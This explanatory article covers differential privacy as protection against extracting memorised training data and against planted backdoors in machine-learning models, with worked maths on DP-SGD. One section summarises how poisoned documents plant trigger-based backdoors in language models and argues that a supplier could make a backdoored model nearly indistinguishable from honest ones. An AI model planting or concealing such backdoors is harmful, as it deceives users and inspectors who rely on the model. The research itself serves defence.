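# Differential-privacy-style guarantees against the extraction of memorised data and backdoors in machine learning models

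## Comparing a model trained with an example to one trained without it

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about procedures that compute something from a collection of data and release the result. Roughly, the procedure must be almost as likely to release the same result when any one person's data is missing. Privacy researchers first developed this guarantee for statistics about groups of people. In machine learning, the released result is a trained model, and researchers use the guarantee in arguments about whether the model will reveal private text from its training data and whether someone has planted hidden behaviour in it. These arguments all depend on how much a model trained with a certain example can differ from one trained without it.

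### Training, and what a language model is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. To set them, a training program draws a small random batch of examples, measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers (the loss), and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this with new batches, often thousands of times.

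The weights usually start at random values, and the batches come in random order. Two runs of the same program on the same data, with different random seeds, therefore end in different weights. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists this randomness as one reason a training run is hard to verify from outside. Because of this randomness, a dataset determines a probability distribution over models, called the model distribution here, rather than a single model.

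A language model is a network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text before it. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example that, after "Mary had a little", a model should assign a high probability to "lamb" and a low one to "the", even though "the" is a common word. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a continuation whose three tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 has probability 1/16. To produce text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. One finished model and one prompt therefore determine a second kind of distribution, called the text distribution, over pieces of writing.

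### Memorising an example

A model that can finish a nursery rhyme has probably met it in thousands of documents, and nobody's secret is at stake. A model that can finish one particular person's email is another matter. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, separated the two cases with a definition. For an example x,

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy on } x \mid x \text{ in the training set}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy on } x \mid x \text{ not in it}]$$

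where accuracy is the share of tokens in x that the model's top guess gets right, and the averages run over random choices of training set and over the randomness of training. A high value means that the model does well on x because it trained on x.

To estimate this, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small language models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. About 100 models therefore trained on any given document, and about 300 did not. An old announcement in capital letters scored 0.65 because the models that had trained on it predicted far more of its tokens correctly than those that had not. An article about stock options scored only 0.036. It was one of many near-identical articles that differ mainly in the company's name, so removing it made little difference while similar articles remained in the training data. Zhang and colleagues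 borrow psychology's distinction between episodic memory of particular events and semantic memory of general knowledge, and want models to have only semantic memory.

A model can still reveal text that has a low counterfactual memorisation score. Models may recite the stock-options template very well, for example, even though it scores close to zero. Extraction means recovering training data by querying a model or reading its weights. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove that neither extraction nor counterfactual memorisation bounds the other when the accuracy score comes only from the model's predictions along the example itself. They construct one training procedure that memorises an example no attacker can extract, and another that lets an attacker extract the full example while every such score stays at zero.

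### Backdoors and poisoned examples

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding or altering training examples, which are called poisoned examples.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, built a harmless backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German when a trigger phrase appears. They checked that the model switched when the trigger was present, and that it continued in English when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar-looking phrase. A backdoor that passes these checks is hard to find by ordinary testing, because ordinary test prompts do not contain the trigger.

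Surprisingly few poisoned examples are enough to plant a backdoor. In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and tried to plant a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish. Each poisoned document was a snippet of normal text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. With 250 such documents the backdoor worked at every model size, and with 100 it did not. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training text. A defence that relies on poison making up a noticeable share of the data is therefore unlikely to work against this attack. Limiting the influence of each single example looks more promising, though the defence would have to withstand the combined influence of 250 examples.

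### The definition

The formal guarantee dates from a 2006 conference paper. The revised version, *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), describes a trusted keeper of a database who answers questions about it and adds random noise to the answers. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues originally called their condition ε-indistinguishability. *Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2006) added a small allowance δ, which produced the form now in general use.

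Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in one unit of data. A randomised algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

For machine learning, A is the training procedure and an outcome is a trained model. S can be any set of models, such as all those that complete "the code to the safe is" with the right code. Adding one unit of data can multiply the probability of getting a model with any given property by at most e^ε, and then raise it by at most δ more. The same limit applies to removing a unit, because D and D′ are interchangeable. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical, which gives perfect privacy but also means that the data had no influence at all. Useful settings are therefore above zero, and an ε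 of 1 allows a factor of about 2.7.

The guarantee uses the factor e^ε because a limit on the absolute change in each probability, even a tiny one, can still allow records to be exposed. Suppose a keeper of 10,000 medical records picks one at random and publishes it in full. Replacing one patient's record with another changes the probability of any outcome by at most 1/10,000, so an additive rule with that threshold would allow the publication, although it always exposes somebody. The multiplicative rule with δ = 0 forbids it, because the probability of publishing the new record rises from zero, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. A δ of 1/10,000 would allow it again, which is why Carlini and colleagues give a δ smaller than one over the number of training examples as the usual choice.

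Differential privacy does not protect against inferences from what a model learns about people in general. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, whom an attacker knows to be a smoker. A differentially private study finds that smoking is associated with lung disease, and the attacker concludes that Alice is at high risk. The attacker would almost surely have reached the same conclusion if Alice had not been in the study, so any harm to her does not come from her record. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between general knowledge and memory of a particular text.

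The definition depends on what counts as a single example, called the privacy unit. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna et al., 2025) describes a Google language model with a billion parameters, trained with differential privacy throughout pretraining, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Its privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document can span several sequences, and two copies of the same sequence count as two units. The stated ε therefore applies to one sequence, not to a whole document or everything one person wrote.

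Papers also define neighbouring datasets differently. Some let the datasets differ by adding or removing one unit, others by replacing one. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a procedure that guarantees a given ε under the first convention may guarantee only 2ε under the second. Readers therefore need to know which convention each paper uses before comparing published values of ε.

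### Closeness of models and closeness of text

The inequality above limits how much including the example can change the probability that training produces a given model. It does not directly limit what any one model will write.

Suppose training can produce only two models. Model 1 answers a certain prompt with a certain sentence 90% of the time, and model 2 never does. With a particular example in the data, training produces model 1 with probability 0.6 and model 2 with probability 0.4. Without the example, these probabilities are reversed. Neither probability changes by more than a factor of 1.5, so the procedure is differentially private with ε of about 0.41 and δ of zero. But the two models still give the sentence very different probabilities, and it is an easy mistake to think that ε keeps those probabilities within a factor of 1.5 of each other.

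The guarantee does apply to averages over training runs. Someone who trains with the example and then samples an answer gets the sentence with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, against 0.36 without the example, a ratio of 1.5. Sampling cannot weaken the guarantee because it is post-processing, a computation on the released result that does not use the training data again. But the probability has to include the randomness of training, because the guarantee is a property of the training procedure, not of a single file of weights.

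Other guarantees constrain the text distribution directly. Near access-freeness, which Che and colleagues describe as a copyright-motivated bound on outputs, limits how far a model's text distribution may lie from that of a model trained without a given work. This kind of guarantee is more natural when the concern is what a chatbot will output, but it does not extend to someone who holds the weights and can examine them in other ways. Neither kind of closeness implies the other, and many wrong inferences in this area come from proving one and then using the other.

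### What people conclude from closeness

The most familiar conclusion is that an attacker cannot extract the data. A model that never trained on Alice's phone number can reveal it only by a lucky guess. If training with her number leads to nearly the same distribution over models, an attacker who queries the model or reads its weights should do only slightly better than a lucky guess. People often apply this conclusion too broadly. Che and colleagues complain that people treat differential privacy as a proxy for protection against every form of memorisation, when the exact relation has been known for only some of them.

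The same reasoning applies to poisoning, with a malicious document in place of Alice's record. A model trained on clean data does not switch to German when the trigger appears. If the guarantee holds, one poisoned document can only slightly raise the chance that training produces a model that does. NIST says that this defence against targeted poisoning, where the attacker wants to change a model's answers on a few chosen inputs, follows directly from the definition but may reduce accuracy. The protection is much weaker against an attacker with 250 documents, because the datasets then differ in 250 units.

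Here closeness benefits the people who use the model and the people whose data went into it, but it can also help an attacker. Suppose a supplier trains a model with a backdoor so that the distribution over its models is very close to the distribution over honest ones. An inspector who receives the model can then do hardly better than guess at random whether it has a backdoor.

There is some tension between this and the argument about poisoning. If no possible test can distinguish two distributions, then entering the trigger and observing the output cannot distinguish them either. But that test would reveal a backdoor that works reliably and whose behaviour clean models do not share. Such a backdoor therefore cannot be hidden from every possible inspector, and any claim that a backdoor is undetectable must assume something about the inspector, most obviously that they do not know the trigger.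 This assumption is realistic because, as NIST notes, a trigger must be rare in normal use or the odd behaviour would give it away.

### The Secret Sharer experiments

Carlini and colleagues ran an early test of the claim about extraction in 2018. They trained a tiny network, with about 600,000 weights, on 5 megabytes of financial news to which they had added a single sentence containing a social security number. Given the start of that sentence and the first few digits, the model supplied the remaining digits.

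To measure this they introduced exposure. Insert a random secret, list every secret of the same format that one might have inserted instead, and rank them all by the probability that the model assigns. Then

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the inserted secret})$$

A secret that the model has not memorised typically has an exposure of about 1. For a nine-digit number, the maximum exposure is about 30. Extraction began to succeed at an estimated exposure of around 31, which is possible because the estimates can slightly exceed the maximum. Common methods for reducing overfitting, such as penalising large weights or switching off random parts of the network during training, did not prevent extraction.

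Differentially private training caps each example's influence on the weights and adds noise. The best model that Carlini and colleagues trained without it had an exposure of 31.0 and gave up the secret. They then trained seven models with differential privacy, and none gave up the secret. At ε = 0.65, exposure fell to 1.1, though the loss on fresh text rose from 1.17 to 1.69. With ε at one billion, exposure was still only 2.8 and the loss was 1.26. The guarantee at that ε allows probabilities to differ by a factor of e to the power of a billion, which is effectively no limit, so it cannot explain why the secret was protected. The capping and noise evidently gave more protection than the theorem guarantees, at least for that secret and the attacks they tried. A better attack might have succeeded, and the theorem does not rule one out at that ε.

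The results for VaultGemma, a far larger model, look similar, and its ε is small enough to give a meaningful guarantee. Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples of training text, prompted the model with 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no exact or approximate memorisation. VaultGemma scored 11 on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, while a non-private Google model of the same size scored 40. Some of that difference may come from the other model's newer design, but Sinha and colleagues judge that private training produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier.

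## How a divergence bound limits every possible test

Suppose an attacker receives a trained model and wants to know whether Alice's record was in the training data. To be safe, assume that the attacker knows every other record, the training code and all the settings. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) say in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* that every method of privacy accounting should assume at least that the attacker has the code. With everything else known, the model must be a draw from one of two distributions over trained models, P if Alice's record was in the data and Q if it was not. The attacker has to decide which from that single draw.

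### The best possible test

A test is any rule that labels a model θ "in" or "out". The rule may be random, so let φ(θ) be the probability that it labels θ "in". The true-alarm rate is the average of φ over models from P, and the false-alarm rate is its average over models from Q. The advantage is the true-alarm rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a test that ignores the model has an advantage of zero.

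If p(θ) and q(θ) are the probabilities of a model under P and Q, then

$$\text{advantage} = \sum_{\theta} \varphi(\theta)\,[p(\theta) - q(\theta)] \;\le \sum_{\theta:\, p(\theta) > q(\theta)} [p(\theta) - q(\theta)] = \text{TV}(P, Q)$$

Since φ lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when φ is 1 wherever p exceeds q and 0 everywhere else. The sum then equals P(S) − Q(S), where S is the set of models that are more likely with Alice's record than without it. No other set has a larger gap between P and Q, so this is the total variation distance, TV. (For continuous weights, integrals replace the sums.) No test can have an advantage above TV, and the test that outputs "in" exactly when the model is in S achieves it. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) states the same limit in terms of errors, with the false-alarm rate and the miss rate adding up to at least 1 − TV.

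In the earlier case where training can produce only two models, model 1 comes out with probability 0.6 if the example is in the data and 0.4 if it is not. The best test is to guess "in" whenever model 1 comes out. This catches 60% of members at a false-alarm rate of 40%, an advantage of 0.2. If the example was equally likely to be in or out, the attacker is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

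Nothing in the proof is specific to privacy. It also applies when P is a supplier's distribution over models with a backdoor, Q is the distribution over models without one, and φ is an inspection.

### Post-processing

Attackers rarely work on the raw weights. They send prompts, fine-tune the model, or train a second network on its answers. Let Proc stand for whatever they do, coin tosses included. A test φ on the result of Proc has some probability ψ(θ) of ending in "in" when it starts from the model θ. But ψ is then itself a test on θ, with the same true-alarm and false-alarm rates, so the limit above already covers it. Hence

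$$\text{TV}(\text{Proc}(P), \text{Proc}(Q)) \le \text{TV}(P, Q)$$

The same substitution works for (ε, δ)-differential privacy. Its inequality holds for every set of models, so it also holds for randomised tests, which are averages over sets.

The guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, because the maximum over φ includes every function from models to verdicts and the proof assumes no limit on the attacker's computing power. Better attacks can get closer to the bound, but none can exceed it.

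The argument assumes that the attacker sees only the released model. Che and colleagues note that the guarantee does not cover an attacker who observes the training run, unless the trainer computed ε for everything that attacker sees.

### From ε to error rates

Let t be a test's true-alarm rate and a its false-alarm rate. Applying the definition of differential privacy to the verdict "in", and then to the verdict "out" with the two datasets swapped, gives

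$$t \le e^{\varepsilon} a + \delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - a \le e^{\varepsilon}(1 - t) + \delta$$

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) also proves the converse. If every test on every pair of neighbouring datasets satisfies both inequalities, the procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private. The two inequalities are therefore equivalent to the definition.

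Set δ to zero, which gives pure differential privacy. The advantage t − a is largest where both inequalities become equalities, at a = 1/(1 + e^ε) and t = e^ε/(1 + e^ε), so

$$\text{best advantage} = \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1} = \tanh(\varepsilon/2)$$

This limit is 0.46 at ε = 1, 0.76 at ε = 2 and 0.999 at ε = 8. In the two-model example e^ε is 1.5, so the formula gives 0.5/2.5 = 0.2, which the best test achieved. Randomised response, an old survey technique, answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and gives the opposite answer otherwise. It reaches the limit at every ε, so a tighter limit requires knowing more about the procedure than its ε.

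Older papers give weaker limits on the advantage, as *Bounding Membership Inference* (Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes. A 2018 limit of e^ε − 1 equals 1.72 at ε = 1, which excludes nothing because an advantage cannot exceed 1. For the same ε, a 2019 paper lowered the limit to 0.63, and a 2020 paper to 0.46.

The advantage is a fairly crude summary, though, because an attacker who wants to accuse someone or sell a list of patients needs few false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and ε = 2, the first inequality caps the true-alarm rate at 0.01 × e², so the test catches at most 7.4% of members.

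The bound also limits how much seeing the model can raise someone's belief that Alice's record was in the data. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the model are the prior odds times p(θ)/q(θ), and that ratio is at most e^ε. At ε = 2, a prior belief of 50% can rise to at most e²/(1 + e²), or 88%. Thudi and colleagues prove a version for any prior. At the same ε, a prior of 1% can rise to at most 6.9%. They therefore suggest training on a random subset of the available data, so that the prior is low.

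| ε (with δ = 0) | Best advantage | Most members caught at 1% false alarms | Highest belief from a 50% prior | Highest belief from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 2.7% | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 7.4% | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 97% |

The inequality also gives a lower bound on ε. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) shows that if an attack catches a fraction t of members at a false-alarm rate of a, ε must be at least ln(t/a). If an attack actually catches half of all members at a 1% false-alarm rate, then ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9.

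### What δ permits

Adding a δ as small as 10⁻⁵ barely changes the best advantage, which Che and colleagues give as δ + (1 − δ) tanh(ε/2). The formula gives the best advantage against a procedure that, with probability δ, reveals whether Alice's record was in the data, and otherwise uses randomised response. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) builds its worst case in the same way, with an outcome of probability δ after which a test makes no errors.

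The limit on belief holds up less well. Thudi and colleagues describe a one-weight model and a data point that is in the training set with probability 50%. A single noisy training step with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ lowers the weight by 1 if the point is present, and either way adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 4. An attacker who says "in" only when the weight falls below some threshold can become as certain as they like by lowering the threshold. With δ = 0, their belief could never pass 73%. But by the Gaussian formula, they would need a weight some 18 standard deviations below its mean to be 99% sure, and in practice that never happens.

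The parameter δ limits the amount by which p exceeds e^ε · q, added up over all the models where it does. A model where p is only slightly above e^ε · q therefore adds very little to this sum. Kifer and colleagues warn that δ is not the probability that the factor e^ε fails to hold, and the same example shows why. The privacy loss at a model θ is ln(p(θ)/q(θ)). When the data point is present, the loss exceeds 1 with a probability of about 4.5 in 100,000, which is several times the stated δ.

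The probability that the loss exceeds ε would not be a very useful definition of δ, because post-processing can raise it. Kifer and colleagues give the example of two independent randomised responses to the same question, each with ε = 1. The combined loss is 2 with probability 53%, 0 with probability 39% (when the answers contradict each other) and −2 otherwise, so it exceeds 0.5 in 53% of cases. If the second answer is discarded, the loss exceeds 0.5 in 73% of cases, even though the attacker has less evidence.

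δ does cap the probability of an outcome that would be impossible without the record. A procedure that publishes the entire dataset with probability δ, and nothing otherwise, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. The same holds for the keeper who publishes one random medical record, once δ is large enough. Gaussian noise never fails in this way, because every output is possible under both datasets. A published pair (ε, δ) is the same in both situations, so a reader has to look at the procedure to find out which one applies.

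### Divergences and the events they control

Total variation distance is one of several divergences in use, which differ mainly in how they treat rare events. Here S is any set of models, and E with a subscript is the average over models drawn from the distribution named in the subscript.

| Divergence of P from Q | Formula | Limit on events |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | largest P(S) − Q(S) | No event's probability changes by more than this amount |
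| Max divergence | largest ln(p/q) | P(S) ≤ e^D · Q(S) for every event, however rare |
| Hockey-stick, at factor e^ε | largest P(S) − e^ε · Q(S) | P(S) ≤ e^ε · Q(S) plus this amount |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | E_P[ln(p/q)] | Limits the average privacy loss, and rare events only weakly |
| Rényi, of order α > 1 | ln(E_Q[(p/q)^α]) / (α − 1) | P(S) ≤ (e^D · Q(S))^(1 − 1/α) |

In each row, D is the value of that row's divergence. Pure ε-differential privacy means that the max divergence is at most ε in both directions. (ε, δ)-differential privacy means that the hockey-stick divergence is at most δ in both directions, and at ε = 0 this divergence is the total variation distance. As *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy* (2026) notes, Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases, and its value at order 1 is the KL divergence. As the order tends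 to infinity, Rényi divergence becomes the max divergence.

KL divergence is an average, and an average can hide a disaster. Suppose that one training run in 10,000 produces a model that recites Alice's nine-digit number. Without her record, a model does this only by luck, with a probability of one in a billion. In all other respects the two model distributions agree. The KL divergence is then

$$10^{-4} \ln\frac{10^{-4}}{10^{-9}} + (1 - 10^{-4}) \ln\frac{1 - 10^{-4}}{1 - 10^{-9}} \approx 0.001$$

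which looks like nothing, although Alice's record made the leak 100,000 times as likely. Total variation distance misses it too, at 0.0001. The Rényi divergence is 2.4 at order 2 and 10.5 at order 10, and the max divergence is 11.5, so the higher orders do pick up the leak. A procedure whose Rényi divergence of order 10 is at most 0.5 could raise the one-in-a-billion chance to no more than about 12 in a billion.

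KL divergence is still useful for limiting how well a test does overall. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, is

$$\text{TV}(P, Q) \le \sqrt{\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)/2}$$

so a KL divergence of 0.02 caps every test's advantage at 0.1. In Alice's case the inequality gives 0.023, when the true figure is 0.0001. And once the KL divergence reaches 2, the inequality gives 1 or more and excludes nothing.

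People who analyse training often keep count in Rényi divergence and convert to (ε, δ) at the end. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) gives a short proof of a conversion. Suppose the Rényi divergence of order α is at most ρ. If e^ρ · Q(S) is no larger than δ^(α/(α − 1)), the limit in the table puts P(S) at δ or below. If it is larger, the same limit gives

$$P(S) \le e^{\rho} Q(S) \cdot (e^{\rho} Q(S))^{-1/\alpha} \le e^{\rho}\, \delta^{-1/(\alpha - 1)}\, Q(S)$$

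Either way, the procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private with ε = ρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1). For example, ρ = 0.5, α = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵ give ε = 1.78. This conversion always loses some information, as *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy* (2024) points out, and several tighter formulas exist. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) contains computer-checked proofs of three conversions. Such proofs seem worthwhile because an algebra mistake could easily lead to a false privacy claim.

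### The trade-off function

The trade-off function fully describes how hard P and Q are to tell apart, which no single number can do. For each false-alarm rate a, it gives the lowest miss rate that any test can reach. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best tests are likelihood-ratio tests, which output "in" when p(θ)/q(θ) is above some threshold.

A procedure is f-differentially private, in the terminology of Dong and colleagues, if the trade-off function of every neighbouring pair lies on or above the curve f. For (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the two inequalities for t and a give

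$$f_{\varepsilon,\delta}(a) = \max\{0,\; 1 - \delta - e^{\varepsilon} a,\; e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - \delta - a)\}$$

and δ = 0 gives the curve for pure differential privacy. Gaussian differential privacy instead compares the attacker's task to telling a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean μ, both with a standard deviation of 1, on the basis of a single draw. Its curve is

$$G_{\mu}(a) = \Phi(\Phi^{-1}(1 - a) - \mu)$$

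where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The best advantage is 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, or 0.38 at μ = 1. Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline. At μ = 3 an attacker can hold both error rates to 7%, which they call basically non-private.

The Gaussian curve is equivalent to a whole family of (ε, δ) guarantees, one for each ε, with

$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \Phi(\mu/2 - \varepsilon/\mu) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi(-\mu/2 - \varepsilon/\mu)$$

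Quoting a single (ε, δ) pair from the family can make a procedure look far less private than it is. At μ = 1, the formula gives a δ of about 0.00005 at ε = 4. That pair alone limits the advantage only to 0.96, while the full curve limits it to 0.38. A published ε of 4 or 8 with a small δ is therefore weak evidence that a good attack exists.

Trade-off functions also determine exactly when post-processing can turn one pair of distributions into another. Some randomised computation can do this if and only if the second pair is at least as hard to tell apart as the first at every false-alarm rate. Dong and colleagues take this result from a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell, and show that neither Rényi divergence nor a single (ε, δ) pair is enough to determine when such a computation exists.

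### Datasets that differ in k units

To compare datasets that differ in k units, change one unit at a time, and let P₀, P₁, …, P_k be the model distributions along the way. Applying the definition at each step gives

$$P_0(S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P_1(S) + \delta \le e^{2\varepsilon} P_2(S) + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta \le \dots \le e^{k\varepsilon} P_k(S) + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}\,\delta$$

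Under group privacy, the guarantee for k units replaces ε with kε. δ grows by much more than a factor of k, because each one-unit step multiplies the δ from the steps after it by e^ε. With VaultGemma's stated ε of 2 and δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, two units give an ε of 4 and a δ of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Ten units give an ε of 20 and a δ of about 0.008. At thirteen units the formula puts δ above 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. Both repeated text and poisoned documents can easily involve more than thirteen units.

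Replacing ε with kε gives a looser bound than necessary. Dong and colleagues get the exact limit by applying the one-unit limit on error rates k times. For example, if ε = 1 and a test has a false-alarm rate of 20%, changing one unit can raise the probability of the verdict "in" from 20% to at most 54%, a factor of e. A second change cannot multiply it by e again, because the result would exceed 1, and the second inequality limits it to 83%. The best advantage for two units is 0.63, whereas tanh(2ε/2) would give 0.76. Che and colleagues prove that no test can reach tanh(kε/2) when k is two or more. Under Gaussian differential privacy the rule is simpler, and μ becomes kμ.

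### Several releases from the same data

A company might train a model every month on largely the same records, and each noisy training run consists of thousands of small releases, one per step. Composition concerns what all these releases reveal together.

Under pure differential privacy, the ε values of two analyses add up. The probability of seeing result x and then result y is the probability of x times the probability of y given x. Alice's record can change the first probability by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it can change their product by at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). This holds even if someone chooses the second analysis after seeing the first result. When δ is above zero, the δs add up as well.

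A plain sum is usually far too pessimistic. Privacy losses add, but they do not all come out at their maximum, just as two randomised responses often contradict each other. Kairouz and colleagues quote a theorem from 2010 that exploits this. By accepting an extra failure allowance δ′, one can replace kε with

$$k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon} - 1) + \varepsilon\sqrt{2k \ln(1/\delta')}$$

For 1,000 releases at ε = 0.01 each, adding the ε values gives 10, while this formula gives 1.6 with δ′ = 10⁻⁵. Kairouz and colleagues also find the exact limit for any number of (ε, δ) releases. Writing it down takes a set of (ε, δ) pairs because, as Dong and colleagues stress, no single pair captures it.

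Under Gaussian differential privacy one pair is not needed. Releases with parameters μ₁, …, μ_n combine to

$$\mu = \sqrt{\mu_1^2 + \dots + \mu_n^2}$$

and Dong and colleagues show that many small releases of almost any kind end up close to a Gaussian curve. Ten releases at ε = 0.32 each are already within 0.013 of the curve for μ = 1. The best advantage is therefore close to 0.38, while adding up the εs would allow 0.92.

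Changing k units multiplies μ by k, but making k releases multiplies it only by √k. The k changed units can all shift one result in the same direction, and noise is added to that result only once. Each new release has fresh noise, and some of the noise cancels out across releases.

### "Cannot be reliably detected" at small and large ε

At ε = 0.1, the best possible test of whether Alice's record was in the data is right 52.5% of the time if the chances were even beforehand, however much computing or prompting the attacker uses. This figure assumes a single trained model. An attacker with 1,000 models, each trained afresh on the same records at ε = 0.1, would face something like μ = 3.2 at worst, and might hold both error rates to about 6%. Sending 1,000 prompts to one model does not raise the limit, because querying a trained model is post-processing.

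At ε = 8 the inequality permits a test that is almost never wrong, though such a test may not exist. The stated ε may be a loose upper bound, as it is for Gaussian noise, or the worst-case pair of datasets may be very unlike real ones. Carlini and colleagues' attacks could not extract the secret they had inserted even at an ε of a billion. But the theorem no longer supports a claim that membership is undetectable at ε = 8, and such a claim relies on the failure of attacks so far.

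The effect of a large ε also depends on what the attacker is trying to learn. At ε = 8, the odds can grow by a factor of e⁸, about 3,000, which is more than enough to settle a yes-or-no question that started at even odds. With the same ε and δ = 0, the chance of guessing a nine-digit number rises from one in a billion to at most three in a million. So the theorem can still protect Alice's number at an ε where it no longer hides that her record was in the data.

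## How training is made to satisfy the bound

Ordinary training offers no useful bound of this kind, because a single unusual example can move the weights a long way. The standard method is still differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016). It adds noise at every training step, where it is easy to limit how far one example can move the weights. Nobody has a good limit on how far one example can shift the final weights of a neural network, so noise added only at the end would have to cover the worst case, and the paper points out that this much noise would ruin the model.

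### One training step

The gradient of an example is a vector with one entry per weight. It points in the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. A step of DP-SGD goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch by including each of the N training examples independently with probability q, which gives B = qN examples on average.
2. Compute the gradient g of each example in the batch separately.
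3. Clip each gradient to a length of at most C, by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by B and move the weights a small distance against the result.
6. Add the privacy loss of this step to a running account.

If the clipping threshold C is 1, clipping shortens a gradient of length 5 to length 1 and leaves one of length 0.5 unchanged. Ordinary training often clips too, but usually after averaging, so one example with an enormous gradient can still determine the direction of the average. Clipping each gradient first ensures that every example contributes a vector of length at most C to the sum, whatever the example contains.

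Adding noise turns this limit into a bound on divergence. The noisy sum follows one Gaussian distribution with Alice's record and another without it. Both have standard deviation σC in every direction, and their centres are at most C apart. The distributions differ only along the line between their centres, which are at most 1/σ standard deviations apart. This gives Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 1/σ, however many weights the network has. At σ = 1, the best test on one noisy sum has an advantage of at most 0.38.

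Every step after the noise is added is post-processing. Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019) note in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* that Adam, a popular optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients, therefore causes no extra privacy loss. However, the divisor in step 5 must be the fixed number B, because the actual batch size depends on whether Alice's record is in the batch. If neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record, the sum can change by up to 2C, so Dong and colleagues use twice as much noise for the same μ.

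### From one step to a whole run

At q = 0.01, each batch has a 1% chance of containing Alice's record. If an attacker does not know which batches contained it, the best advantage they can get from one noisy sum falls from 0.38 to 0.0038.

A run has many steps, each starting from the weights that the earlier ones produced. For T steps, Bu and colleagues derive the approximation

$$\mu \approx q\sqrt{T\,(e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1)}$$

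The formula comes from adding up variances. Let ℓ be the ratio of the two normal densities at the outcome of a step, so that the ratio for a sampled step is 1 − q + qℓ. Without Alice's record, ℓ has mean 1 and variance e^(1/σ²) − 1, so the ratio for the sampled step has variance q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1). When q is small, the logarithm of this ratio, which is the privacy loss, has almost the same variance. The variances of the T steps add up, and by the central limit theorem the total loss is close to normal. The privacy loss between two normal distributions a distance μ apart has variance μ², and equating the two variances gives the formula.

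With q = 0.01, σ = 1 and T = 1,000, training uses each example about ten times, and μ is 0.01 × √(1,000 × (e − 1)), or about 0.41. The best advantage is 2Φ(0.207) − 1, or about 0.16, so an attacker who starts at even odds is right at most 58% of the time. The same run has an ε of about 1.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and that pair alone would allow an advantage of 0.67. If every step used the whole dataset, μ would be about 32 and there would be almost no privacy.

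These figures assume an attacker who sees the noisy sum from every step. An attacker who sees only the final weights has less information and may be much less successful than the bound allows.

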